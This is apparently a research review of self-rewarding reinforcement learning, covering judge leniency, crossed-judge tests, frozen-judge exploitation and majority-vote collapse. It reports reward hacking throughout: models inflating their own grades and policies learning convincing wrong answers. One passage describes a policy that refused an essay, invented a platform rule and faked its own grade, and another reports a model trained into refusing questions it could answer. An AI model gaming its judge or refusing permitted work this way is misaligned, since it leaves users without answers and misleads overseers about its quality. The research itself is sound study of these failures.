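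It is natural to choose checkpoints by a model judge's score. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports choosing them by the reward they earn on held-out examples, but acknowledges that its judge had not yet been compared with humans or other judges. That judge was a separate model with access to the source document. With a live self-judge, each checkpoint would grade itself by its own standard.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how selection of this kind can bring out behaviour that ordinary training does not. They focused on algorithms that change their own future data. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

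In "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift", an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick it up more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In these terms, training on the answer term alone gives a self-rewarding model a hidden incentive to be a lenient judge, because leniency would raise the score but the update doesn't push towards it.

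Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to see which training methods reveal a hidden incentive. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the random variation from the other at the next step. The learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

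In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds one point to the next round's reward. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers trained the agents to care only about the current round, so an agent passes by defecting.

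Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but they often failed when population-based training was added with large populations. This method runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards were the same as before, and each learner's own updates were still short-sighted, but a second process outside those updates now determined which learners survived.

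They suggest two reasons. First, selection can measure performance over a longer period than a single update, so it captures delayed benefits. Second, it can favour a learner that is benefiting from its own earlier behaviour, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. This correlation can cause failures even without an outer selection process. An agent trained with Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it too was set to value only the current reward.

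As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's behaviour went to another learner. This worked well in the simple tests, except in some small populations with very frequent selection. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more.

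These learners had no judge to corrupt, but the same logic applies to choosing between checkpoints. If a developer compares checkpoints' self-scores at the end of training, a checkpoint that judges more leniently gains an advantage, even though the one-step updates did not reward leniency. Scoring every checkpoint with the same frozen judge would remove this advantage, but it would still favour answers that exploit that judge's errors. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, which avoids both issues as long as the set is representative.

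### When leniency pays more than accuracy

Suppose a model gets 20% of its problems right, and its judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If each accepted answer scores 1 and each rejected answer scores 0, the mean score is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

If accuracy rises by ten percentage points and the judge stays the same, the mean score rises from 0.58 to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If instead the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers rather than 50%, with accuracy unchanged, the score rises to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66, a gain twice as large. A developer choosing between these two checkpoints by self-score would keep the one with the more lenient judge.

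More generally, let a be the accuracy, T the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The mean score, as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also writes it, is

aT + (1 − a)F.

Raising accuracy by a small amount d adds d(T − F), because each newly correct answer swaps a chance F of acceptance for a chance T. Raising the false-positive rate by d adds d(1 − a), because the change affects only the wrong answers. So leniency towards wrong answers pays more per point when

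1 − a > T − F.

The left side is the error rate. The right side is the judge's discrimination, meaning how much more often it accepts correct answers than wrong ones. In the example, the error rate is 0.8 and the discrimination is 0.4.

The comparison reverses for a strong model with a good judge. If the model is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, the discrimination is 0.7 and the error rate is only 0.1. A one-point increase in accuracy then adds seven times as much expected reward as a one-point increase in false acceptance. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where the model is often wrong and the judge has trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones.

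Leniency also reduces how much reward the model gains from accuracy. Once the judge in the original example accepts 60% of wrong answers, raising accuracy by ten percentage points adds 0.03 to the reward, down from 0.04, while raising false acceptance by ten points still adds 0.08. If the judge came to accept wrong answers as often as right ones, getting more answers right would add nothing.

These calculations compare rewards, but training does not simply move towards the behaviour with the highest reward. If an update contains only the answer term, the reward gained from leniency does not push the judge towards it, whether that gain is 0.08 or 0.8. Updates that do reinforce the grade may easily make the judge more lenient, because the judge in the example already accepts half of the wrong answers. That gives training many undeserved passes to reinforce, more than the one in five answers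 that are correct.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how fast and in which direction a model learns when the judge makes errors at fixed rates. In their analysis, wrong answers become rarer if T − F is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. As long as T − F stays positive, a less accurate judge only slows the improvement. Their experiments on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards showed the same reversal. For the example above, where T − F is 0.4, they would predict that the model improves, even though leniency would yield twice as much reward.

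They would also predict slow progress. In their equation, the speed of learning is proportional to p²(1 − p)², where p is the share of wrong answers, and to a factor for how noisy the rewards are. With the same judge, a model that is wrong 80% of the time learns less than half as fast as one that is wrong half the time. A model that never produces a correct answer cannot learn, because it has no correct answers to reinforce.

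The main weakness of this analysis is that it assumes the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. In practice, some wrong answers are more convincing than others, and training can shift the policy towards those. One of Wang's judges initially accepted 80% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones, yet the policy trained on its scores fell from 33% accuracy to 9%. Rad and colleagues note that T and F may drift as the policy and the judge change together, and Wang's result shows that they can drift even when only the policy changes.

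It is less clear how often this happens. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that training pushes a model into its judge's blind spots because high rewards are easier to get there. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) did not find training moving further into blind spots when the judge was a set of code tests that accepted too many wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. An average can therefore look stable while training repeatedly rewards the same mistakes.

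### The crossed judge test

A rising self-score does not show which of these has happened, even when accuracy is also measured. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions while the same model checked each answer against a list of requirements. Its measured reward improved, but its accuracy on a test with programmed rules fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They attribute this to the judge learning to approve almost every answer. That is plausible, but the same two trends could appear if the answers had shifted toward errors the judge misses.

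A crossed judge test separates changes in the answers from changes in the judge. Researchers save a copy of the model before and after training, and have each copy answer the same held-out problems. Each copy then grades both sets of answers, which gives four mean scores. The table shows how each route alone would affect the example that started at 0.58.

| What happened in training | Old answers, old judge | New answers, old judge | Old answers, new judge | New answers, new judge |
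|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers improved | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| The update reinforced high grades | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Developers differentiated the score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Answers drifted into blind spots | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| A side effect changed the judging | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 or 0.66 | 0.50 or 0.66 |
| Developers selected by self-score | 0.58 | 0.58 or 0.66 | 0.66 or 0.58 | 0.66 |

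A judge that training has made more lenient scores the old answers higher than it did before, whereas answers that have become better or more convincing score higher even with the old judge. Selecting by self-score can produce either pattern or a mixture, because it keeps whatever raised the final score.

The old judge may score the new answers higher because they are better or because they have drifted into its blind spots, so the test also needs an answer key or human ratings. If the scores rise but accuracy does not, the answers have only become more convincing to the old judge.

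Existing studies have run parts of this test. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) monitors commercial judges by having them repeatedly grade a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes in the product under evaluation cannot affect those items, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini judge with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. *DRACO* (2026) changes only the judge, sending the same judging requests from a training run to a different checkpoint, but it measures agreement with a stronger model rather than correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* instead keeps the original judge, has it grade new answers, and finds that it accepts more of the wrong ones.

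Grading only old answers with the new judge could miss a problem. Dash and colleagues point out that a self-judge has to be accurate on the answers the current policy writes, which may differ a lot from those in a fixed test set. For example, the policy and judge might change together so that the policy picks up a phrase that only the new judge rewards. The new judge's score for the new answers would then rise, while the other three scores stayed at 0.58.

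The two effects also don't add up exactly. If accuracy rises to 30% and the false-positive rate rises to 60%, the final score is 0.69. Adding the separate gains of 0.04 and 0.08 to the starting score would give 0.70, but higher accuracy leaves fewer wrong answers for the lenient judge to accept.

Training can make the judge lenient in several ways that produce the same scores, so the test can detect leniency but not identify its cause. To check whether reinforcing the grades caused it, researchers could repeat the run but exclude the grade's tokens from the update. If the new judge still scored the old answers higher than the original judge did, and researchers had not chosen the checkpoint by its self-score or backpropagated through the score, the leniency would have to be a side effect of training on the answers.

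## Controlled experiments in which a model's own verdict is its reward

Africa and Ting tested their lemma by training Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In Control, the reward is an external measure of the answer's quality, and the model gives no grade. In Honest, the model also grades its answer, but the reward ignores the grade. In Selfgrade, the grade is the reward. Honest and Selfgrade use the same grading prompt, so any extra grade inflation in Selfgrade should come from the link between grade and reward.

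The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit sums, and summarised news stories in one sentence. The external measure for summaries was ROUGE, which scores how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run cycled through 100 examples for 500 rounds, with one answer per round. Training changed only a small set of weights added to the model.

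The effect was largest on summaries. In the Selfgrade condition, where Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy, measured by ROUGE, stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation was about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest.

More than half of the inflation therefore appeared even when a high grade brought no reward. Some of that 0.55 may come from the measure, because a good summary that uses different words from the reference might deserve a grade of 0.7 and still get a low ROUGE score. But both conditions used ROUGE, so this cannot easily explain the extra 0.37 in Selfgrade. Higher grades may account for only part of that 0.37. If the Honest models' summaries were about as good as those in Control, their average grade was about 0.75. Making the grade the reward would then have raised grades by about 0.2, and worse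 summaries would account for the rest.

Mistral kept getting about 75% of its sums right even as it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that it may have treated the task and the grade as two separate rewards that could be added together. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and nothing in the training removed that ability.

These results show what happens when a model controls its own grade, but not that training damaged its ability to judge. Someone who fills in their own bonus form may write "10" every time and still know good work from bad. To test for damage, researchers would have to ask the trained model to grade other models' answers, or to pick the better of two summaries, with no reward at stake. Africa and Ting graded only the models' own fresh answers.

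Africa and Ting propose decoupling the grade from the reward. In the Honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative on sums and film reviews, so decoupling worked well where the right answer was clear. But the reward in that condition comes from an external measure, and self-reward is supposed to work without one. Africa and Ting also warn that decoupling might fail with a model that understood how its grades affect people's trust or deployment decisions, because it could inflate its grades without any direct reward for doing so. Their experiment did not test this.

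A weaker form of decoupling, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, keeps the self-reward but leaves the grades themselves out of the update.

### Self-judged training on school maths

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested this arrangement on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged every answer without seeing the answer key. Training then made the model more likely to give answers it had accepted, relative to answers it had rejected for the same problem. The model had to answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first, which was meant to keep its accuracy low.

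After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of answers on 1,319 test problems, up from 72% before training, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. These figures are averages over three runs. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

A control run used the same data and training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. So the inflation came from rewarding the model's own verdicts, not from the data or training method alone.

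The study also had the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training, on 128 test problems. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. With a model twice the size, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Since the same judge graded both sets, the answers must have become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and no more elaborate. They were neatly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

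Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers written after it than of those written before. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a Qwen judge with 14 billion weights. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree didn't help much. In the run where this panel did best, it still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the panel's unanimous verdict became the training reward, its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%.

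Models from other families also accepted the errors, so the errors seem to exploit something these judges have in common, such as a tendency to accept a tidy solution without checking each calculation. If the model had learned a signal that only the model itself could detect, the other families should not have accepted them.

The failure doesn't happen every time. The study included five runs with Gemma in both roles, differing only in random seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of them, without better accuracy, and fell slightly in the other two. When a Qwen judge regraded the answers from three of the runs, its false-positive rate rose from 0.35 to more than 0.6 in the two where acceptance had risen, but not in the third. Chance events early in training may determine whether the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, so a single run without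 the failure is weak evidence that a method is safe.

### The error rate as a ceiling

The size of the gap depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. The judge's acceptance rate, as before, is aT + (1 − a)F, where a is accuracy and T and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers it accepts. Subtracting the accuracy gives

gap = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T).

The first part is the credit given to wrong answers, and the second is the credit denied to correct ones. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so that F and T are both 1. The first part then equals the error rate, 1 − a, and the second is 0, so the gap can never exceed the error rate.

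A model that gets 20% of problems right can overstate its success by up to 80 percentage points, while a model that gets 90% right can overstate it by at most 10. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* compares this ceiling, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap it observed:

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths without reasoning | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
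| Qwen3-8B, school maths without reasoning | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The results are much milder when accuracy is high. On factual questions, the judge was slightly too strict. The row for maths with reasoning comes from one run.

The paper calls the bound falsifiable, which is true only if the bound is calculated from accuracy before training. If accuracy and acceptance are measured on the same answers, no experiment could break it, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of them. The calculation from earlier accuracy assumes that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged, and Wang's experiments with separate judges contradict that assumption. The policy whose accuracy fell from 33% to 9% had a ceiling of 0.67 based on its initial accuracy, but its judge came to accept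 almost all its answers, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy reached about 0.9.

The ceiling could also explain why Africa and Ting found much more inflation on summaries than on film reviews (0.92 against 0.20). They suggested that ambiguous tasks make honest work look less rewarding, so that a guaranteed top grade is more attractive. But measured accuracy on summaries was 0.05, so inflation could reach 0.95, whereas Mistral's 75% accuracy on sums limited it to 0.25. A model that always gave itself full marks would produce much the same pattern, whether or not the task was ambiguous.

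### Making the judge answer first

A finished solution can persuade a judge that reads it, even when the solution is wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a Qwen judge was told to work out the problem itself and to reject when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers written after training. The study then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted a solution as accepted only if the answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the solution was in the judge's prompt throughout.

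A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If the policy's answer is 31 and the correct answer is 41, the judge will accept 31 only if it also gets 31. Its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, and will usually be well below it, because a problem has many possible wrong answers. When this judge solved the problems without seeing any solution, it got 93% right, which sets the limit at 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers was more than ten times over that limit, so it cannot have been working independently, regardless of its instructions.

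The remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. Here, the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy that had to answer without reasoning. The experiment deliberately created that difference. A developer who had such a judge could train the policy on the judge's answers and wouldn't need its verdicts. On coding problems, where the study selected among finished programs without any training, committing first made the smallest judge worse. Most of its own programs were wrong, and the gap between its verdicts and the test results grew from 0.59 to 0.64. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, the gap fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

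The two answers must also be easy to compare. Numbers are easy to check for a match, but two good summaries of the same article may share few sentences. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* leaves open-ended work for future research and suggests that the judge could commit to criteria or tests instead.

The last requirement is that the judge and the policy make different mistakes, which is harder to guarantee when they share weights. Rewarding the policy for matching the judge's answer would reinforce any error that both make. This did not happen in the short runs that used such a reward. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's solution, the study found that it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy prevented inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

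### Separate judges fail as well

Several experiments from 2026 show that a frozen judge with its own weights doesn't prevent this failure, so shared weights aren't necessary for it. Wang recorded acceptance for 11 pairings of a policy with a frozen judge, and it rose in all of them.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the judge. When the smaller policy trained against an OLMo judge with 1 billion weights, its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while acceptance reached 100%. With a Qwen judge of 7 billion weights, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%. Judges that were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones before training were generally less likely to accept the policy's wrong answers. Size alone was a poor predictor across model families, because judges with 7 or 8 billion weights from three developers differed widely in how readily they accepted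 wrong answers.

Exploitation also occurs with much larger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The trained model's accuracy on validation problems rose from slightly below the judge's own, which was about 67%, to a peak of about 73%. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. When the judge was weaker, the trained model exploited it sooner.

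This early improvement is missing from the self-judged runs on school maths, which may have been too short or too restricted to show it. The improvement also creates a practical problem, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. The reward looks good both before and after the peak. Kenton and colleagues found that adding a critic trained to argue that the solution was wrong raised the peak to about 75% and delayed the decline. The critic used the same weights as the policy and needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing at length.

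Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policies learned to get nearly full marks from them, while the scores the large model gave the policies fell. When the small judges reasoned first, the large model's scores rose too, which seemed to solve the problem.

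When asked for an essay on good habits, one of these policies refused, invented a platform rule banning such essays, inserted a line that made the response appear to end, and added a note praising the refusal as correct. This fooled both the small judge and the large model, and on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy beat its comparison model in about 90% of creative writing tasks. The policy had in effect included its own grade in the answer, and separate judges accepted it, so self-assessment can corrupt a reward even if the system never asks the policy for a grade.

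### How a policy finds a flaw

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a policy produced each of 14 known tricks, such as answering with a lone bracket, and how often a judge accepted it. Multiplying the two rates gives the expected share of answers that earn an undeserved reward through that trick at the start of training. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that always works but appears in only 0.5% earns about one. In all 12 of the main runs where a policy exploited a trick, the first one it exploited had the highest product. The trick with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only six of those runs.

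The researchers had planted the tricks in the policy's earlier training. Policies without planted tricks produced almost none of them and exploited none in 300 steps, even against a judge that often accepted them. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When most honest attempts fail, an accepted trick may be the only rewarded answer in its group, and the update then strongly reinforces it. This fits the results in self-judged maths, where the gap was large only when the model was usually wrong.

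Shared weights could also make the failure more likely, because the errors a self-judging model makes most often might also be the ones it accepts most readily. Lyu and colleagues point out that the two rates in the product can move together in this way, but they tested only separate judges. The evidence from self-judging is mixed. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted 65% of its own wrong maths answers. Llama accepted only 48% of the same answers, which fits the idea, but Gemma accepted 76%. When Llama judged its own wrong answers, it accepted 13%.

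A model that learns to exploit a judge on training problems does not necessarily exploit it on new ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", using separate, fixed judges to reward them. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. On training questions, the judge used to train a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

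This seems to conflict with the maths experiments, which measured inflation on problems the models had not trained on. The type of answer may explain the difference. Learning to give a wrong capital for France doesn't help with Peru, because each capital is a separate fact, but a style that makes one wrong worked solution convincing can do the same for another. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer did carry over. When the grader rewarded long answers, answers to new questions also became longer in all eight runs that tested this.

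A judge that rejects most answers in a category can also make the model refuse new questions in that category. In one case, a strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former countries. After training, the model refused 98% of the new questions of that kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time. Training on a judge's verdicts can thus make a model refuse questions without removing much of its ability to answer them.

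### Whether shared weights make it worse

Shared weights are not necessary for the failure, since policies exploit separate judges too, and they are not sufficient either. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The task was Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With three of the four judging prompts, the policy found ways to get wrong answers accepted. With the most explicit prompt, training went much as it did when a program checked the answers, and performance rose by about 20% in both cases.

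The conditions were favourable, because the judge saw only the final answer, without any argument that might have swayed it, and checking a Countdown answer is much easier than finding one. But the policy, judge and task were the same under all four prompts, so the instructions made the difference between success and failure. The researchers found the working prompt by revising it to reduce false acceptances, which requires a way to recognise them.

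*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also used a frozen copy of the starting policy as judge, for medical advice and academic questions. The copy checked each answer against criteria written for that question, and the method gave more of the reward to the words that had most influenced the verdict. Models trained this way scored higher than models trained with two simpler reward methods. A larger model outside the training did the final scoring, so the higher scores can't come simply from the model overrating its own answers. But Liu and colleagues' results show that answers that exploit the training judge can also get high scores from a large outside model, so these scores are weaker evidence than scores based on an answer key.

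A frozen copy of the policy no longer shares its weights once training starts, so a direct test of shared weights needs a judge that changes with the policy. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, compared both kinds of judge in a model trained to answer questions by searching for information. One version used the original model as a fixed judge, and the other used a judge that shared the policy's weights throughout training. The version with shared weights reached the highest accuracy and was still improving at the end, which is the opposite of what the wireheading comparison would suggest.

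The researchers' explanation is that a model that gets better at searching also gets better at checking what others have found. In the full system, the same network also wrote the questions and was trained separately as a judge. When the researchers stopped updating the judge, the question writer learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses and progress stalled. Sharing weights may therefore help when the judge also gets its own training. The experiment does not show that a judge that changes only as a side effect of training on answers would stay accurate for long.

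*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that sharing weights between roles can limit reward hacking. If a network that answers questions is also trained to judge and edit, those two roles constrain most of its weights, so the answering role has fewer ways to gain undeserved reward without disturbing them. But the proof considers only changes that leave judging and editing unaffected. It therefore excludes changes that make the judge more lenient, through which a self-rewarding model could gain reward.

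*More Convincing, Not More Correct* provides the closest comparison between a self-judge and an outside judge. On the 128-problem test, the Qwen model ended with a gap of about 0.61 when trained on its own verdicts and 0.40 when trained on a Llama judge's verdicts. This could mean that sharing weights makes the failure worse, but the Llama judge was also stricter from the start. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a self-judge and an outside judge with the same initial rates of true and false acceptance on the policy's answers, which none of these experiments had.

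### Which judge produced which score

The crossed judge test requires the old and new judges to each grade both the old and new answers. Africa and Ting's Selfgrade figures all come from the current model grading its current answers, so they cannot show whether the original model would have given the later summaries similar grades, or whether the trained model would have inflated the grades of the earlier ones. A change in grading is the most likely cause because the update directly reinforced high grades, but the experiment did not isolate it.

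For the school maths runs, the check with the original judge fills in a second part of the test. It also suggests that changes in the answers were enough to produce the whole rise. After training, the model got 30% of the 128 problems right, and the original judge accepted 89% of its wrong answers. If that judge also accepted about 96% of the correct ones, as it did on the larger test before training, its overall acceptance would be

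0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.89 = 0.91.

That matches the overall acceptance of 0.91 that the study reports for this set, so a more lenient judge isn't needed to explain the result. The judge may still have become more lenient, but acceptance is so close to its maximum that a further increase would be hard to see. Having the trained model judge the answers from before training would test this, but none of these studies reports that result. Experiments with frozen judges can't provide it because the judge never changes.

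The self-judged experiments are also small. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion weights, far below the leading systems of 2026, and the clearest evidence comes from school maths with reasoning switched off. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* mostly ran two rounds of training on 128 problems each, and Africa and Ting's 500 rounds used only 500 graded answers in total. Kenton and colleagues used a far more capable model but gave it a separate judge. Wang's results suggest that a larger self-judge might be harder to fool, but the policy would also be more capable. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether the judge or the policy improves faster with scale.

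## Training runs that reward confidence or agreement

When training rewards agreement or confidence, a program computes the reward by counting final answers or averaging probabilities. The model doesn't read an answer and judge whether it is good, as it does when it writes a verdict. Researchers have run this kind of training for hundreds of steps while checking accuracy against a hidden answer key, so their results cover both the early gains and what follows.

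### From useful votes to a single answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights on its own majority votes. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Solutions that reached the most common final answer earned the reward. After one update, the changed model voted on the next 16 problems, so what counted as correct changed with the model.

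A model can learn from a vote because the most common of 32 answers is right more often than a single answer. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers are spread over many numbers, the most common answer will almost always be right.

At first, voting worked about as well as an answer key. The researchers trained the model on each of three problem sets and tested it on problems from other maths contests. With each set, the voting model's peak accuracy was roughly twice that of the untrained model. With two of the sets, it also matched the best accuracy reached by training on true answers. With the third, a harder set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached.

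In the DAPO run, the reward then jumped towards its maximum while accuracy on the test problems collapsed. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every problem, along with a few unrelated words. When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1 instead of the correct answer, 8.

As Shafayat and colleagues point out, this is an optimal policy for the reward they used. If all 32 solutions end in 1, all 32 match the majority and earn the full reward. Training also doesn't move the model out of this state, because every score equals the group's average and the update neither reinforces nor discourages any solution. The words before the answer could decay into noise because the vote counted only final answers.

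The update in these runs contained only the answer term, which makes well-scored answers more likely. The judge still changed because it was a vote among the policy's own answers, so making an answer more common also made it more likely to win the next vote.

A Qwen model with 14 billion weights also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7-billion-weight model collapsed on an easier set after more than two passes through it. But when the researchers kept only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up for three passes. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left little to learn from. When 29 of 32 solutions agree, each of them scores only 0.09 above the group's average. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that models collapse sooner on hard problems because learning to answer them consistently is easier than learning to solve them.

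### The arithmetic of sharpening

He and colleagues analyse voting as a process that amplifies whichever answer already has the most votes. In each round, the objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, scaled by the regularisation strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

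In a vote, the majority answer has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0. If the majority answer starts with a share p of the probability, its new share is

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a 40% share. Multiplying 0.4 by e gives 1.087, so the share after one round at the optimum is 1.087/(1.087 + 0.6), or 64%. If each later round starts from the previous round's model and also reaches its optimum, the share rises to 83% after the second round and 93% after the third. A rival answer that started at 30% would by then have about 3%. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the shares would be the same even if the rival were right.

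He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds take the majority answer's share to 100%. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The theorem as stated requires only that the share rise every round, which is not enough. For example, a share that rose from 40% to 45%, then to 47.5%, with each step half the size of the last, would never pass 50%.

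Real training takes only a partial step each round, so the figures of 64%, 83% and 93% show the fastest the share could rise. If each update covered a tenth of the full step, the share would go from 40% to 42%, 45% and 47%. It would still approach 100%, but over many more rounds.

The calculation also measures the penalty from the current model, so the reference point moves every round. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the optimum would stay fixed and the share would stop at 64%. In practice, a fixed reference point protects less than this suggests, because developers choose a small β. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which makes the multiplying factor e^200, large enough to permit a share indistinguishable from 100% even with a fixed reference point. Their default runs had no penalty, and adding one delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

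The assumption of a stable majority held when He et al. tested it directly. They trained a model on four problems, one at a time, using 1,024 answers in each vote. The leading answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. Ordinary runs use far fewer votes, often eight. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one will win at least five of eight votes about a quarter of the time.

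The theorem cannot account for the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. If majority answers never changed, the model would settle on its initial majority answer to each problem, and accuracy would rise to that of the first vote and stay there. A model that answers 1 to every problem must have changed its majority answer on most of them. The theorem also implies that the vote can't become more accurate, but sometimes it does. Both results can be explained only if training on one problem changes the model's answers to others.

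### How one problem's reward changes the answers to others

He et al. studied this by training a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 rounds each. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. In 22 of the 25 runs, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once, depending largely on whether the answer with the highest reward was usually correct.

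The effects on other problems were more surprising. The researchers trained a model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right. In a larger test, they trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet the model's accuracy on two maths contests improved.

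Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on wrong answers can have this effect. Each of their updates combined the gradients from 256 problems, with 16 answers per problem, and changed weights that all the problems share. In the batches they measured, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself and matters mainly if many wrong votes move the weights in the same direction.

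Correct labels push the model in partly the same direction, so their combined effect grows with batch size much faster than that of unrelated errors. A hundred equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times a single push, because they mostly cancel, while a hundred in the same direction add up to a hundred times a single push.

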